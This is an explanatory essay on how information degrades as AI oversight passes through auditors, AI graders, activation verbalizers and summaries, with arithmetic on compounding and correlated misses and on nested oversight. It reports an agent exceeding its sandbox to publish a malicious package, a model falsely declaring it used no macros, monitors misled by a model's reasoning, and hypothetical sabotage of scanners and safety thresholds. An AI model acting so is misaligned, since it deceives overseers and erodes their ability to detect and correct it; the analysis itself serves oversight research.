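# How Fidelity Is Lost When AI Oversight Passes Through Several Interpreters

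## The chain between a model and the people who rely on reports about it

AI oversight means finding out what an AI model does, and as far as possible why, so that people can correct it, restrict it or decide against releasing it. The people who can do these things include company executives, regulators and customers choosing a product. Few of them examine the model themselves. They read a report about it, and the report's author, sometimes another AI model, probably relied on software that searched records of the model's activity or translated them into ordinary language.

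The *target model* is the model under oversight. The *raw evidence* is the uninterpreted record: transcripts, the model's written reasoning, logs of its tool use, and its *activations*, the lists of numbers it computes internally while processing text. An *auditor*, human or AI, investigates the target model and reports findings. The *chain* is the series of interpreters between the target model and the person who decides. A *hop* is a handover in the chain, where one party's output becomes the next party's input. A hop can lose important information or add something that wasn't in the record.

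### Why overseers delegate

The most obvious reason is volume. In 2026 Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, searched about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had reached the open internet during tests meant to run offline. A first pass, which looked for signs such as public web addresses, selected 9.2 million transcripts, and Claude then reviewed them. A person spending one minute on each would need about 153,000 hours, or more than 75 working years. A minute would also be too short to read much of the transcript of a run that had gone wrong, since those runs lasted roughly 10 to 34 hours each.

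The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as serious. Anyone who repeats that there were four is relying on both filters. An earlier automated search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed the batch containing the fourth incident, and staff found that batch only while assembling records for METR, an outside evaluator.

Smaller organisations face the same problem of scale. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had an incident in July 2026 in which AI agents in a cybersecurity test acted against real people and organisations. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, staff reviewed 122 runs using automated scanning and expert reading, and found 19 out-of-scope actions in 10 of them. The institute then scanned around 40,000 older transcripts, containing close to four million messages, according to iTnews'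 *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

Extra staff would not help with activations, because nobody can read them. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that older tools for analysing activations produce output that trained researchers still have to interpret. Newer tools produce ordinary prose, but they generate hundreds of tokens (words or pieces of words) for every activation, so a 3,000-token response could produce something like a million tokens of commentary. Researchers therefore take a sample and have another model read it.

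That last step is becoming normal. Taylor, a researcher at UK AISI, notes that AI systems increasingly monitor the written reasoning of other AI systems. In its incident assessment, Anthropic relied heavily on AI graders to classify the target models' reasoning and answers, and acknowledged that it could not check all of their output by hand.

Even with more readers and cheaper tools, people would have another reason to delegate. Passi and Singh (2026), who drew on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents, point out in *The Oversight Fallacy* that an agent loses much of its practical value if users must review every action. They say users also hand over discretion, because the agent decides how to do the task as well as doing it. They compare this to a scientific paper that reports that the researchers "cleaned the data". The researchers had to judge which measurements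 counted as errors, and a reader of the paper cannot see those judgements. An agent's result can likewise reach users without the method that produced it.

### How oversight works now, and how it may change

In May 2026, UK AISI published *Loss of Oversight*, in which Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues study where AI oversight is heading. They interviewed 25 experts from AI companies, government, non-profits and universities, reviewed the literature, and added their own analysis.

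Overseers have a fairly good picture of current models. They watch what models do, read the step-by-step reasoning that models write while working (the chain of thought), run staged tests and probe activations. These techniques largely work on today's systems, according to UK AISI's *Will it become harder to oversee AI systems?*. Taylor, giving a personal view, called current oversight "Not great, not terrible" and thought overseers can usually catch a model that deliberately does something bad.

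The techniques depend on properties of models that could change. For instance, today's models reason in readable text, and this chain of thought is currently the most informative signal overseers have. Taylor and colleagues identify more than twenty ways such properties could erode. Some erosion is already visible, as models increasingly recognise tests and adjust their behaviour. A switch to designs that reason in internal states, without any text, would be far worse, and the experts disagreed about whether it will happen. UK AISI adds that some loss could go unnoticed because developers do not routinely track many of these properties.

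These are forecasts gathered in interviews, not measurements. Still, if chains of thought disappear or stop being informative, it seems hard to avoid adding an interpreter to the chain. A person can read a chain of thought unaided, but activations, one of the main fallbacks, always need an interpreter. According to Taylor's summary of the study, simple methods for interpreting activations are entering production use, but the more advanced ones are not yet mature enough for broad safety-critical work. Overseers may therefore have to rely on longer chains with less proven parts.

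### One chain, from activations to a reader

A study from Anthropic illustrates this chain. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) investigates whether Claude Opus 4.6 recognises that it is being tested when it does not say so. If a model behaves differently once it recognises a test, the test is a poor guide to its behaviour in ordinary use. One test in the study was SWE-bench Verified, in which a model has to fix problems from real software projects.

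For each transcript, the researchers picked 50 tokens at random from the model's responses and recorded the activation at each. A *verbalizer*, a model trained to describe another model's activations in ordinary language, wrote a short text about each activation. A grading model then marked whether each text showed awareness of a test. If at least one of the 50 texts did, the transcript counted as aware. The researchers compared the resulting rates across many evaluations and wrote a paper. Anthropic then published a summary for the public, and people read the summary.

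| Party | Works from | Works without |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalizer | The activation at one token | The transcript and every other activation |
| Grading model | The verbalizer's text | The activation behind the text |
| Researcher | A rate for each evaluation, plus a sample of the texts | Most of the texts, and everything outside the 50 tokens, unless someone goes back |
| Writer of the public summary | The paper's figures and caveats | The individual texts, unless someone goes back |
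| Reader | A percentage in a sentence | The sampling, the one-is-enough rule and the grader |

The researchers are the last people in this chain who can easily check the original transcripts, and doing so was useful. Two of 50 transcripts from coding work inside Anthropic were flagged as aware, but when the researchers read them, they found that both were conversations about designing evaluations.

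To check the grader, two of them also graded 186 of the verbalizer's texts by hand, and their marks agreed with the grader's 97% of the time. This is good evidence for one hop, that the grader sorts texts much as a person would, but it doesn't show whether any given text matched its activation. The sorting is also debatable, since "Consistent with swebench task format" counted as awareness, and one could argue that recognising a format is different from suspecting a test.

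Nobody can check the verbalizer's part directly, since there is no independent record of what the model believes. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues instead made changes that ought to raise or lower the model's suspicion that it is being tested, such as adjusting the activations or rewriting prompts to look more like real requests. The measured rate mostly moved as expected. They concluded that the measure works for comparing one evaluation with another, but warned that it is uncalibrated, so a rate of 20% does not mean that the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. They also called the one-in-fifty rule arbitrary.

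The original finding was that on 26% of SWE-bench problems, the grader marked a text from at least one of 50 sampled activations. In Anthropic's public summary, the verbalizer's texts indicate that "Claude is aware it is being evaluated on 26% of problems". The summary warns that the texts can be wrong but omits the warning about calibration. Dubach, in *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, retold the result as "Claude is thinking it is being tested". Dubach was a careful reader who, in the same piece, faulted Anthropic's announcement for skipping problems that the paper admits. Through these small changes in wording, an index for comparing tests came to be presented as a count of thoughts.

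### What fidelity means

*Fidelity* is how far a report preserves what the raw evidence shows about the question to be decided. Let H be the claim that the decision turns on, E the raw evidence and R the report. Someone with unlimited time and skill who worked through all of E would arrive at a probability P(H | E). The same person, given only R, would arrive at P(H | R). The closer the two probabilities are, the higher the fidelity of R for that decision. This applies to reports the statistical idea of a *sufficient* summary, which loses nothing on a given question. In practice nobody computes either probability, but a reviewer can still look for places where the report would lead a reader to a different conclusion than the evidence would.

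Since H is part of the definition, a report's fidelity is always relative to a particular H. The 26% figure works well for deciding which of two tests has the greater need for more realistic prompts, because that decision only requires a comparison, but it works badly for deciding how many of the model's SWE-bench results to distrust.

A report can fall short in four ways, and real cases of each are easy to find.

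*Omission* means leaving out information that is relevant to the decision. In one of Anthropic's staged tests, the model has an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, and it sometimes writes openly that it suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that their measure detected less awareness in this test than the model's own words showed. The responses were thousands of tokens long, and a sample of 50 random tokens mostly missed the small part where the model stated its suspicion.

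*Distortion* changes something that the source does contain. Anthropic (2026) had to correct the executive summary of the system card (the safety document that accompanies a release) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, because the summary gave the alignment risk as "low" and the body gave it as "very low". The difference matters because Anthropic later used the same two ratings to report a real change in its assessment. When it released the 5.1 versions, after the cybersecurity incidents, it announced that the risk was now low rather than very low.

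*Confabulation* means adding a specific, plausible statement that the source does not support. Given a text about Korean historical records, the verbalizer got the subject right but added the name of a source, the "Joseon Wangjo Sillok", that the text never mentions.

*Loss of verification status* occurs when a report repeats a claim but omits whether anyone has checked it. When Anthropic first disclosed three of its incidents, it explained that Claude appeared to have attacked real systems because it thought they were part of a simulation. The evidence for that belief was Claude's own written reasoning, which nobody had yet tested. Anthropic later wrote that it should have avoided such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

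### Two hard cases

The most serious of those incidents is a good test of the definition. During a hacking exercise, Claude Mythos 5 reached the real internet through a configuration error and published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed. Someone could write a two-sentence report stating that the operators had told the model it had no internet access, and that the model repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. Both sentences would be true, but a reader would probably conclude that only the operators had made a mistake.

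Suppose H is the claim that the model would have held back had it suspected that the systems were real. The two true sentences lead a reader towards accepting H, but the fuller record is evidence against it. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the same model the outputs that the model had received, one at a time, and the copies judged 79% of them to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion at about 1% of its steps. The researchers also replayed the moment just before the model committed to its plan, adding signs that the systems were real. The share of replays in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside its sandbox stayed near 45%. Only a blunt statement that the host was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route. The report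 therefore has low fidelity on H, even though both of its sentences are true.

A correct verdict reached on the wrong grounds is harder to assess. When Anthropic ran one of its existing monitors over the transcript of another incident, the monitor correctly flagged it, but did so because the target model had noticed the harm and written about it. When the monitor was shown only the actions and their results, it flagged nothing. Under the definition, the flag still has high fidelity for deciding whether someone should open the transcript, even though its grounds were poor. But a report that the monitor caught the attack is badly misleading for deciding whether to trust the monitor with the next incident, because the next model may not write anything down.

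A report can also be right by luck when it overstates the evidence. Suppose the evidence supports a 60% chance that a model hides its mistakes, the report presents this as settled, and the model later turns out to hide them. The report's conclusion was true, but its fidelity was low because it gave readers more confidence than the evidence justified. Fidelity depends on how well a report matches the evidence, regardless of what later turns out to be true.

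### Deception and poor measures

Two other problems can leave a decision-maker just as badly informed, and they need different remedies.

Deception by the target model corrupts the raw evidence before the first interpreter sees it. During training, Claude Mythos Preview was told to complete a task without macros. It used one anyway and added a line to its script declaring that it had used none. An auditor who repeated that declaration as fact would produce a low-fidelity report, because the same script contains the macro. If the declaration were the only surviving record, the same report would be completely faithful to the evidence but still false.

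In practice, the two problems can occur together. The monitor from the previous example flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's reasoning, and about 50% when Anthropic removed the reasoning. The monitor had the evidence of harm in both cases, but the model's reasoning led it to dismiss that evidence. This did not require an intention to deceive, and Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading.

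The other problem is a poor choice of what to measure. Before these incidents, Anthropic had never tested its models on a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no solution within the permitted scope. Even if every report on the tests it did run had been flawless, readers would have been no better prepared. Comparing those reports with their transcripts would not have exposed the gap, because no transcript of such an exercise existed.

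## How errors add up along the chain

Information about Claude's activations passed through a verbalizer, a grading model, a team of researchers and a writer before it reached the readers of Anthropic's public summary. If each of them gets things right nine times out of ten, the final sentence is usually less reliable than that, because each party can only work with what the previous one passed on. How much less reliable depends mostly on whether anyone goes back to the raw evidence and whether the interpreters tend to fail on the same cases.

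### The limit on what a report can carry

*Mutual information*, written I(H; E), measures how far the raw evidence E reduces uncertainty, on average, about the claim H that the decision turns on. Its unit is the bit, and one bit is enough to settle a yes/no question that started at even odds. Suppose an auditor writes a report R1 from E, and a second interpreter writes a summary R2 from R1 alone. According to the *data processing inequality*, a standard result in information theory,

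I(H; E) ≥ I(H; R1) ≥ I(H; R2).

However skilled the second interpreter is, R2 can't restore what R1 left out.

*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) gives a short proof for AI agents that pass messages to each other, and the proof also applies to reports. Someone who has E could write the report herself by following the auditor's procedure, including any random choices, and then make the decision the report's reader would make. Her error rate would equal the reader's. Since she may also have better ways to use E, the lowest error rate achievable from E can't be higher than the lowest achievable from R1. The two are equal when R1 is a sufficient summary for H.

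Ao and colleagues derived a formula for the size of the loss in *On the Reliability Limits of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Planning* (2026). According to the summary in Anchan and Sen's *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026), the loss under a logarithmic scoring rule equals the average divergence between the forecast an ideal reader would make from the full record and the forecast that reader would make from the message. This is the gap between P(H | E) and P(H | R) that defines fidelity, averaged over cases. *What Must LLM Agents Communicate?* (2026) makes this gap measurable by generating artificial cases from known probability distributions, so the researchers know the correct forecast and can score an AI reader's answer against it.

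The inequality assumes that each party learns about H only through the previous party's output. An auditor who has studied similar models also has outside knowledge, and may therefore know more about H than E alone would allow. By contrast, the verbalizer's invented "Joseon Wangjo Sillok" made its description more specific without adding any information about the Korean text.

### Why a summary can still help its reader

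The inequality also assumes readers who use everything they receive, which no real overseer does. The transcripts that Anthropic searched contain at least as much information as any summary of them, but an executive who received them all would learn very little from them before the decision was due.

In *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020), Xu and colleagues address this problem by measuring information by what a reader can extract with a limited set of prediction methods. Their example is an intercepted, encrypted message about an opponent's plans. In the ordinary sense, the message is full of information about those plans, because unlimited computation would decrypt it, but it is useless to a reader who can't decrypt it. Decryption therefore creates *usable* information, so the data processing inequality doesn't hold for usable information. *Data Checklist*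 (2024), a paper on testing datasets, points out that this doesn't contradict the original theorem, since the transformation only makes existing information easier to use.

A verbalizer's paragraph is a clear case, since it contains less information than the activation behind it but a person can read it.

Whether a summary gains more in usability than it loses in content seems to depend on how much the reader has to process. Tran and Kiela tested AI systems on questions that required linking several facts. With the same reasoning budget, a single model matched or beat teams of agents at every budget except the smallest, which left too little room for useful reasoning. *PACE* (2026), a study of multi-agent systems, gives two conditions for this kind of result: the total budget is fixed, and the single agent's reasoning doesn't get worse as its context grows.

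Anchan and Sen tested what happens when the reasoning does get worse. They asked a small open model, gpt-oss-20b, to keep the running balance of an account. Some entries referred to earlier ones only by number, so a reversal might cancel a deposit from up to twelve steps earlier without repeating the amount. In one setup, a single agent read the whole growing record. In the other, a fresh agent took over after every five transactions with only a short note from its predecessor.

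| Transactions in the ledger | One agent with the full record | Fresh agents working from notes |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 49% | 64% |
| 50 | 4% | 18% |
| 100 | 0% | 10% |

*Share of ledgers with the correct final balance, 100 ledgers at each length.*

The agents with less information did better at every length. The single agent made an error on 2.7% of steps while its record was under 2,000 tokens, and on 71% once the record passed 36,000. A handover did little harm by comparison. Anchan and Sen's estimate amounts to a drop of about 3.5% in the chance of getting the next few steps right, and the uncertainty range included no drop. They calculated that handing over becomes worthwhile at about ten transactions, although they didn't test any ledger that short.

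This is decent evidence that a summary can beat the full record for a reader who is struggling with it. But it comes from one small model on one task, and the designers knew in advance what the next agent would need. They told each agent to write down the balance, the open holds and the last twelve transactions. An auditor often doesn't know in advance what information will be needed. If someone later asked whether the transactions' memo lines contained anything odd, the single agent could look, but the last agent in the relay would probably have no information about them.

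An interpreter who can return to the source partly escapes the trade-off, because it is no longer true that each party sees only the previous party's output. R2 now depends on E as well as on R1, so it can contain more information about H than R1 did, though still no more than E (setting outside knowledge aside). Ao and colleagues distinguish returning to the source from doing more work on the same material. In their example of the latter, a critic notices that a proposed schedule exceeds capacity without opening another record. A second reviewer can likewise catch contradictions in an audit report by rereading it, but has to open the transcripts to find out what the auditor left out. Anthropic's researchers did this with the two coding conversations flagged for test awareness.

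### Two calculations

Now suppose that nobody goes back, and that the chain passes along a plain verdict, such as whether a model hides its mistakes. At each hop there is a probability e that the verdict flips, independently of what happened before. If the verdict is right with probability p before a hop, then afterwards it is right with probability p(1 − e) + (1 − p)e, because it either was right and stayed so or was wrong and flipped back. Subtracting one half from each side shows that the verdict's lead over a coin toss shrinks by a factor of 1 − 2e at every hop. If the verdict starts out correct, then after n hops

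P(right) = (1 + (1 − 2e)^n) / 2.

With e = 0.1, this gives:

| Hops | Chance that the verdict is right | Information left about an even-odds question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.53 bits |
| 2 | 0.82 | 0.32 bits |
| 3 | 0.756 | 0.20 bits |
| 10 | 0.554 | under 0.01 bits |

The figure for two hops is 0.82 rather than 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 because, one time in a hundred, a second flip undoes the first. Errors rarely cancel this way in longer reports, since a paragraph can be wrong in many ways and few later mistakes would happen to correct it.

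Information falls faster than accuracy. A verdict that is right three times in four has lost four-fifths of the bit it started with. The effect is clearest when the problem is rare. If one model in ten hides its mistakes, a "yes" is correct only half the time after one hop, because the many honest models produce as many false alarms as the few dishonest ones produce true alarms. After three hops, a "yes" is correct about a quarter of the time.

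In many audits, the greater worry is that errors run in one direction, with problems being lost on the way to the decision-maker. The *sensitivity* of a checker is the share of real problems that it reports. Suppose tests on known problems give a sensitivity of 0.9 for the auditor's search tool, 0.8 for the auditor and 0.9 for the person who writes the summary. A problem reaches the decision-maker only if all three pass it on. If their misses are unrelated, the sensitivity of the whole chain is 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.648, so more than a third of real problems never reach the decision-maker.

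A clean report is less reliable than the summary-writer's accuracy alone suggests. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 models have a serious problem and there are no false alarms. The chain reports about 65 of the 100 and misses about 35. The decision-maker therefore receives roughly 935 clean reports, of which about 35, or 3.7%, are wrong. A reader who knows only that the summary-writer catches 90% of problems would expect 10 misses among 910 clean reports, or about 1.1%. The real risk is more than three times as high, even though the 90% figure is correct.

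Improving the strong hops doesn't help much. Even a perfect tool and a perfect summary would raise the chain's sensitivity to only 0.8, because the auditor would still miss a fifth of the problems.

### When interpreters miss the same things

The figure of 0.648 depends on the misses being unrelated. If the tool, the auditor and the writer all overlook the same kind of problem, the chain does better than that figure, because a problem the tool has already missed can't be lost again later.

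The opposite happens when checkers back each other up. Suppose the same three now examine the raw evidence separately, and any one of them can flag a problem. Each extra checker is useful because it can catch what the others missed, but it can't catch problems that fall in a blind spot they all share.

| How the misses fall | Sensitivity when all three must pass the problem on | Sensitivity when any one can raise the alarm |
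|---|---|---|
| On different cases as far as possible | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Unrelated | 0.648 | 0.998 |
| On the same cases as far as possible | 0.80 | 0.90 |

Together, the three independent checkers overlook 2 problems in 1,000 if their misses are unrelated, but 100 if their misses overlap, which is no better than one good checker alone. If the misses overlap, an organisation that multiplied the miss rates would underestimate the number of overlooked problems by a factor of fifty.

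The better result in series isn't very reassuring either, because the missed fifth of problems is then likely to be all of one type, perhaps the subtlest, and every report about that type will show no problem.

Running the same model many times and taking a vote has a similar limit. Anchan and Sen show that adding votes removes the errors that vary from run to run but leaves those that most runs share. In their example, each run fails 5.5% of the time and the correlation between runs is 0.12. If the shared errors come from a single common cause, no number of votes brings the failure rate below about 0.7%. Other patterns with the same correlation could leave it as high as 3.1%, so measuring the correlation only narrows the range of possible limits. They also multiply a verifier's sensitivity by the chance that it doesn't share the cause of the original error. A verifier that would otherwise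 catch 90% of errors, but shares the cause in 30% of cases, catches 63%. They suggest, as an untested hypothesis, that a verifier starting afresh shares fewer causes than a model rechecking its own work.

In *Beyond Single-Agent Safety*, Bisconti, Galisai and colleagues (2025) expect AI overseers to overlap considerably with the models they supervise, because they represent the world in similar ways and can inherit those models' biases. They recommend varied sources of evidence and separate lines of authority. Their paper is conceptual and reports no measurements, but Anthropic's incident data point in the same direction, since the monitor that read Mythos 5's written reasoning mostly accepted the model's mistaken account. Anthropic's transcript search also had Claude reviewing Claude, so multiplying the two filters' sensitivities, even if someone had measured them, might not give the right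 overall figure.

### Williamson's model of control loss

Economists used this arithmetic long before AI. Williamson's *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967) uses it to explain why firms can't grow indefinitely. It defines control as the fraction *a* of a superior's intentions that a subordinate carries out. If the fraction is the same at each level, a firm with n levels achieves a^(n−1) of what its head intended. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) gives an example in which 90% of instructions reach the middle manager intact and 95% of those reach the worker, which leaves 85.5%.

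Williamson expected a loss at every level because of experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which each person reproduced a story or drawing from the previous person's version. In one series of 18 copies, an owl turned into a recognisable cat. Bartlett also noticed that his subjects often believed they had kept everything important, which suggests that asking interpreters whether they left anything out is a weak check.

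In a firm, information travels up and instructions travel down, and both lose accuracy along the way. Adding a level can still be worthwhile, because each manager then has fewer people to supervise. A hundred workers need three levels if each manager handles ten people and four if each handles five. With *a* at 0.9, control is 0.81 in the three-level firm and 0.729 in the four-level one. The extra level improves control only if closer supervision raises *a* above roughly 0.93. Williamson's full model balances the revenue from growth against such losses. It has a best number of levels, which is larger when control at each level is better.

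Marris and Mueller disputed the result in 1980, arguing that errors grow only in proportion to the number of levels and that monitoring can reduce them. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reply that no amount of monitoring makes a copy more faithful than its original. That seems right for a manager who has only the message, but wrong for one who visits the shop floor. The data processing inequality doesn't apply to the second manager, who no longer depends on the message alone. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also reject Calvo and Wellisz's argument that the limit on firm size disappears if workers can't tell when someone is watching.

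The paper adds a model of what happens over time. A badly informed superior asks worse questions, receives less relevant answers, and is then even worse informed. In ten simulated runs of 100 rounds, control collapsed suddenly and permanently in eight. However, this result depends heavily on one modelling choice. In an earlier version, the quality of answers fell in proportion to the quality of questions, and control never collapsed. The researchers thought this unrealistic and made the relationship steeper. They say the model proves nothing. The mechanism is still plausible for AI oversight. An executive misled by one report may commission the next audit on the wrong question, and even an accurate answer may not correct the mistake.

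### Weaker models overseeing stronger ones

Williamson's trade-off also appears in proposals for *nested oversight*. A trusted model oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then becomes trusted and oversees a stronger one still, until the last overseer faces a model that people couldn't supervise directly. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried to calculate how often this would work in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*.

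They began with single steps, in the form of games between an overseer (the "Guard") and a model trying to defeat oversight (the "Houdini"). They gave each model separate ratings for the two roles using Elo, the system that chess players use. In Elo, the Guard's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((Houdini's rating − Guard's rating) / 400)),

so a Guard with an equal rating wins half the time and a Guard 400 points behind wins one game in eleven. They then plotted these ratings against the models' general ability, for which they used scores from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two answers is better. They expected a line with two flat ends, since a model below some level can't play the game at all and one above some level has nothing left to learn.

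| Game | The overseer's task | Effect of greater general ability | Estimated success across a 400-point ability gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers identify a hidden killer through discussion and votes | Both sides improve, overseers faster | 13.5% |
| Debate | A judge decides which of two debaters is right | The judge improves, debaters don't | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | A reviewer spots a malicious change in a program | Both sides improve, attackers faster | 10.0% |
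| Wargames | A monitor stops an AI from escaping a fictional company | The monitor improves, the escaping AI barely changes | 9.4% |

The rate for Debate looks much better than the others partly because a judge who guesses is right 50% of the time. In Backdoor Code, the more able attackers produced working backdoors more often, but overseers caught working backdoors at about the same rate whoever had written them.

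The success rates in the table already assume the best number of levels. To find that number, Engels and colleagues divided the ability gap into n equal steps and multiplied the overseer's chances of winning at each step, because a single failure breaks the sequence. In the simplest case, where a point of general ability is worth a point in the game for both sides,

P(all steps succeed) = (1 + 10^((D − G + G/n) / 400))^(−n).

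Here G is the gap in general ability between the first overseer and the final target, and D is the target's lead in the game if the two play each other directly.

If the gap G is 800 points and D is 400, the game favours the overseer by 400 points when both sides are equally able. Crossing the gap in one step then succeeds 9% of the time. Two steps succeed 25% of the time and four steps 33%, which is the maximum. Ten steps succeed only 23% of the time, because each step is easy but there are too many chances to fail. If the game favours neither side, one step is always best. With a gap of 400 points, for example, using two steps instead of one lowers the chance of success from about 9% to about 6%.

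An extra level of oversight therefore needs to bring some benefit to justify its losses. In nested oversight it narrows the gap at each step, in Williamson's firm it gives each manager a smaller team, and in the ledger experiment it leaves a shorter record to read. A hop that exists only because one department forwards its findings to another usually adds losses without any such benefit.

The percentages are not very reliable. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps, never a nested sequence. They treated the steps as independent, while acknowledging that dependence between real steps could make errors either compound or fade. Their 14 models ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 points in general ability, a spread of 274, so every estimate for a 400-point gap extends the fitted lines beyond any gap they observed. The strongest model was a version of GPT-4o, far behind the models of late 2026,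 and the attackers misbehaved because they were prompted to. The finding that results depend on the game is more reliable. In this model, nested oversight works well only where the task already favours the overseer, and a developer can try to design such tasks.

If a developer repeats the whole procedure for every new generation of models, and any failure is permanent, even a 90% chance of success each time leaves less than a 50% chance of avoiding failure through seven generations.

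### When AI helps to build its own overseers

All these calculations assume that each interpreter has a fixed, measurable reliability. That assumption is doubtful if the models under oversight helped build the interpreters.

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines the safety case that Google DeepMind published for Gemini 2.5 Pro. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. DeepMind argued that the model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming, meaning covertly pursuing goals that its developers don't share, because it lacked the necessary stealth and awareness of its own situation. The argument about stealth assumed that DeepMind would oversee AI systems at least as well as it oversees human employees. The reviewers answered that such oversight isn't stable if AI contributes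 to the monitors, evaluations and logging systems that will later oversee AI, a problem they call *circular dependence*.

A misaligned model that maintains internal software might make a code scanner skip certain files, or loosen a threshold in the scoring of a safety test. Each change would lower coverage by only a few percentage points, and a colleague who has come to trust AI-written code could approve it. Months later, the company would test a more capable successor against the weakened standard.

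The earlier arithmetic shows why this is worse than an ordinary weak hop. Suppose a monitor's sensitivity has fallen from 0.9 to 0.6, but the test that measures it has changed too and still reports 0.9. If one model in ten has a serious problem and the monitor raises no false alarms, readers of a clean report will believe the remaining risk is 1.1% when it is about 4.3%. Measuring the monitor again with the same test won't reveal the difference. Someone would have to check the test, then whatever they used to check it, and so on, which Barrett and colleagues describe as an infinite regress. Gaps in logging are even harder to detect, because the log someone would check for them is itself incomplete.

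None of this requires a misaligned model. In another of their scenarios, staff hand more and more work to AI because it has done well so far, until nobody understands the safety systems well enough to notice a fault. The reviewers consider this highly plausible unless strong countermeasures are in place, and rate the plausibility of deliberate sabotage as low to moderate but rising. Both judgements come from structured brainstorming by six people who set out to find weaknesses and had little contact with DeepMind. They report no actual case of either.

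They also found that DeepMind's case gave no evidence that its layers of oversight fail independently, and multiplying the layers' miss rates is valid only if they do. Among other remedies, they want the evaluation software itself to be independently verified. If the verifiers rely on tools that the same models helped to write, those tools will need verifying too.

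## Tools that describe a model's internal states in words

A verbalizer is an interpreter built from the model it interprets. In Anthropic's version, both the verbalizer and the tool that scores its descriptions start as copies of the target model. A verbalizer's descriptions are harder for a reader to check than an auditor's summary, because the source is a list of numbers rather than a readable transcript.

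### From activation to text and back

An *autoencoder* compresses something and then rebuilds it from the compressed version, which is normally a short list of numbers. In the *natural language autoencoder* that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced in May 2026, the compressed version is a few short paragraphs of English. One round of training works like this:

1. The target model reads some text, and the researchers record its activation at one token, usually in a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model.
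2. The verbalizer receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description of a list of numbers. Where a word would normally stand, the researchers insert the activation. The verbalizer then writes up to about 500 tokens.
3. A second model, the *reconstructor*, reads only this description and produces its own list of numbers as a guess at the original activation.
4. The researchers measure the squared distance between the guess and the original. They adjust the reconstructor to make the distance smaller, and they reward the verbalizer for descriptions that lead to a small distance.

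They report the result as the *fraction of variance explained* (FVE):

FVE = 1 − (average squared distance from activation to reconstruction) / (average squared distance from activation to the mean activation)

A reconstructor that ignored the description and always guessed the mean activation would have an FVE of 0, and a perfect one would have an FVE of 1. An FVE of 0.7 means that the reconstructor's error when it uses the descriptions is 70% lower than if it always guessed the mean. It doesn't mean that 70% of the statements in the descriptions are true.

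Plain copies of the target model can't do this, because they have never been given an activation in place of a word and respond with nonsense. The researchers gave both models a *warm start*. Claude Opus 4.5 read thousands of truncated passages and described what a language model would probably be attending to where each one stopped. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries. This brought the FVE to about 0.3 to 0.4, and joint training then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8.

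The descriptions are readable because the verbalizer's warm start trained it to imitate readable summaries, and because later training penalises it for straying too far from them. The scoring does not require English, let alone accurate English, and in some early runs without a warm start the text became garbled while the FVE went up. The summaries were one model's guesses about another, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the prompt they used to produce them "deliberately leads the witness" and introduces unknown biases.

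### Asking questions of an activation

*Activation oracles* do a similar job without a reconstructor. In *Activation Oracles*, Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer ordinary-language questions about activations given to them as input. They used about a million examples of three types. Some asked about the instructions the target model had received, some asked yes/no questions about a text (such as whether a film review was positive), and some asked for the words just before or after the activation's position. The researchers knew the right answers from the text itself, so they could train the oracle directly on those answers.

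An auditor can ask an oracle about whatever they care about, but the question also gives the oracle something to guess from. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues built oracles, simple rewordings of a question shifted the scores by as much as ten percentage points. One oracle, asked why a model had answered a query about bypassing electronic locks the way it did, gave a confident story about memorable brand names. Karvonen and colleagues likewise found that their oracles often guess wrong, and that they answer anyway because they were not trained to express uncertainty.

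An autoencoder describes a model's internal state without being asked a question, so it can't guess from the question's wording. An unexpected theme in its description is therefore more informative than one in an oracle's answer. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. In one case, the autoencoder's descriptions kept mentioning Russian long before the reply began, and even before the prompt mentioned vodka. An auditor using an oracle would have had to think of asking whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker. The descriptions led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which the prompt had been translated into English but the response was still in the original language.

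### What the descriptions make up

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 verbalizer on ordinary text to find out how often its descriptions are wrong. A smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, split each description into claims and checked whether the text supported them. Haiku made some mistakes, but the main patterns are fairly clear.

False claims about the input were common and stayed roughly as frequent throughout training, even though the FVE rose and the descriptions became more useful on tests with known answers. Some of these gains in usefulness were small. In one classification test, for example, accuracy went from 83% to 86%.

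Claims about themes were more reliable than claims about details. The verbalizer was usually right that a passage concerned the records of a Korean dynasty, less often right about which historical figure the passage named, and least often right about quotations it claimed the passage contained. Most of the false claims were related to the subject. This helps a reader who only wants the gist, but it also makes the errors harder to notice, because a wrong king from the right dynasty is much more believable than a king with no connection to the subject.

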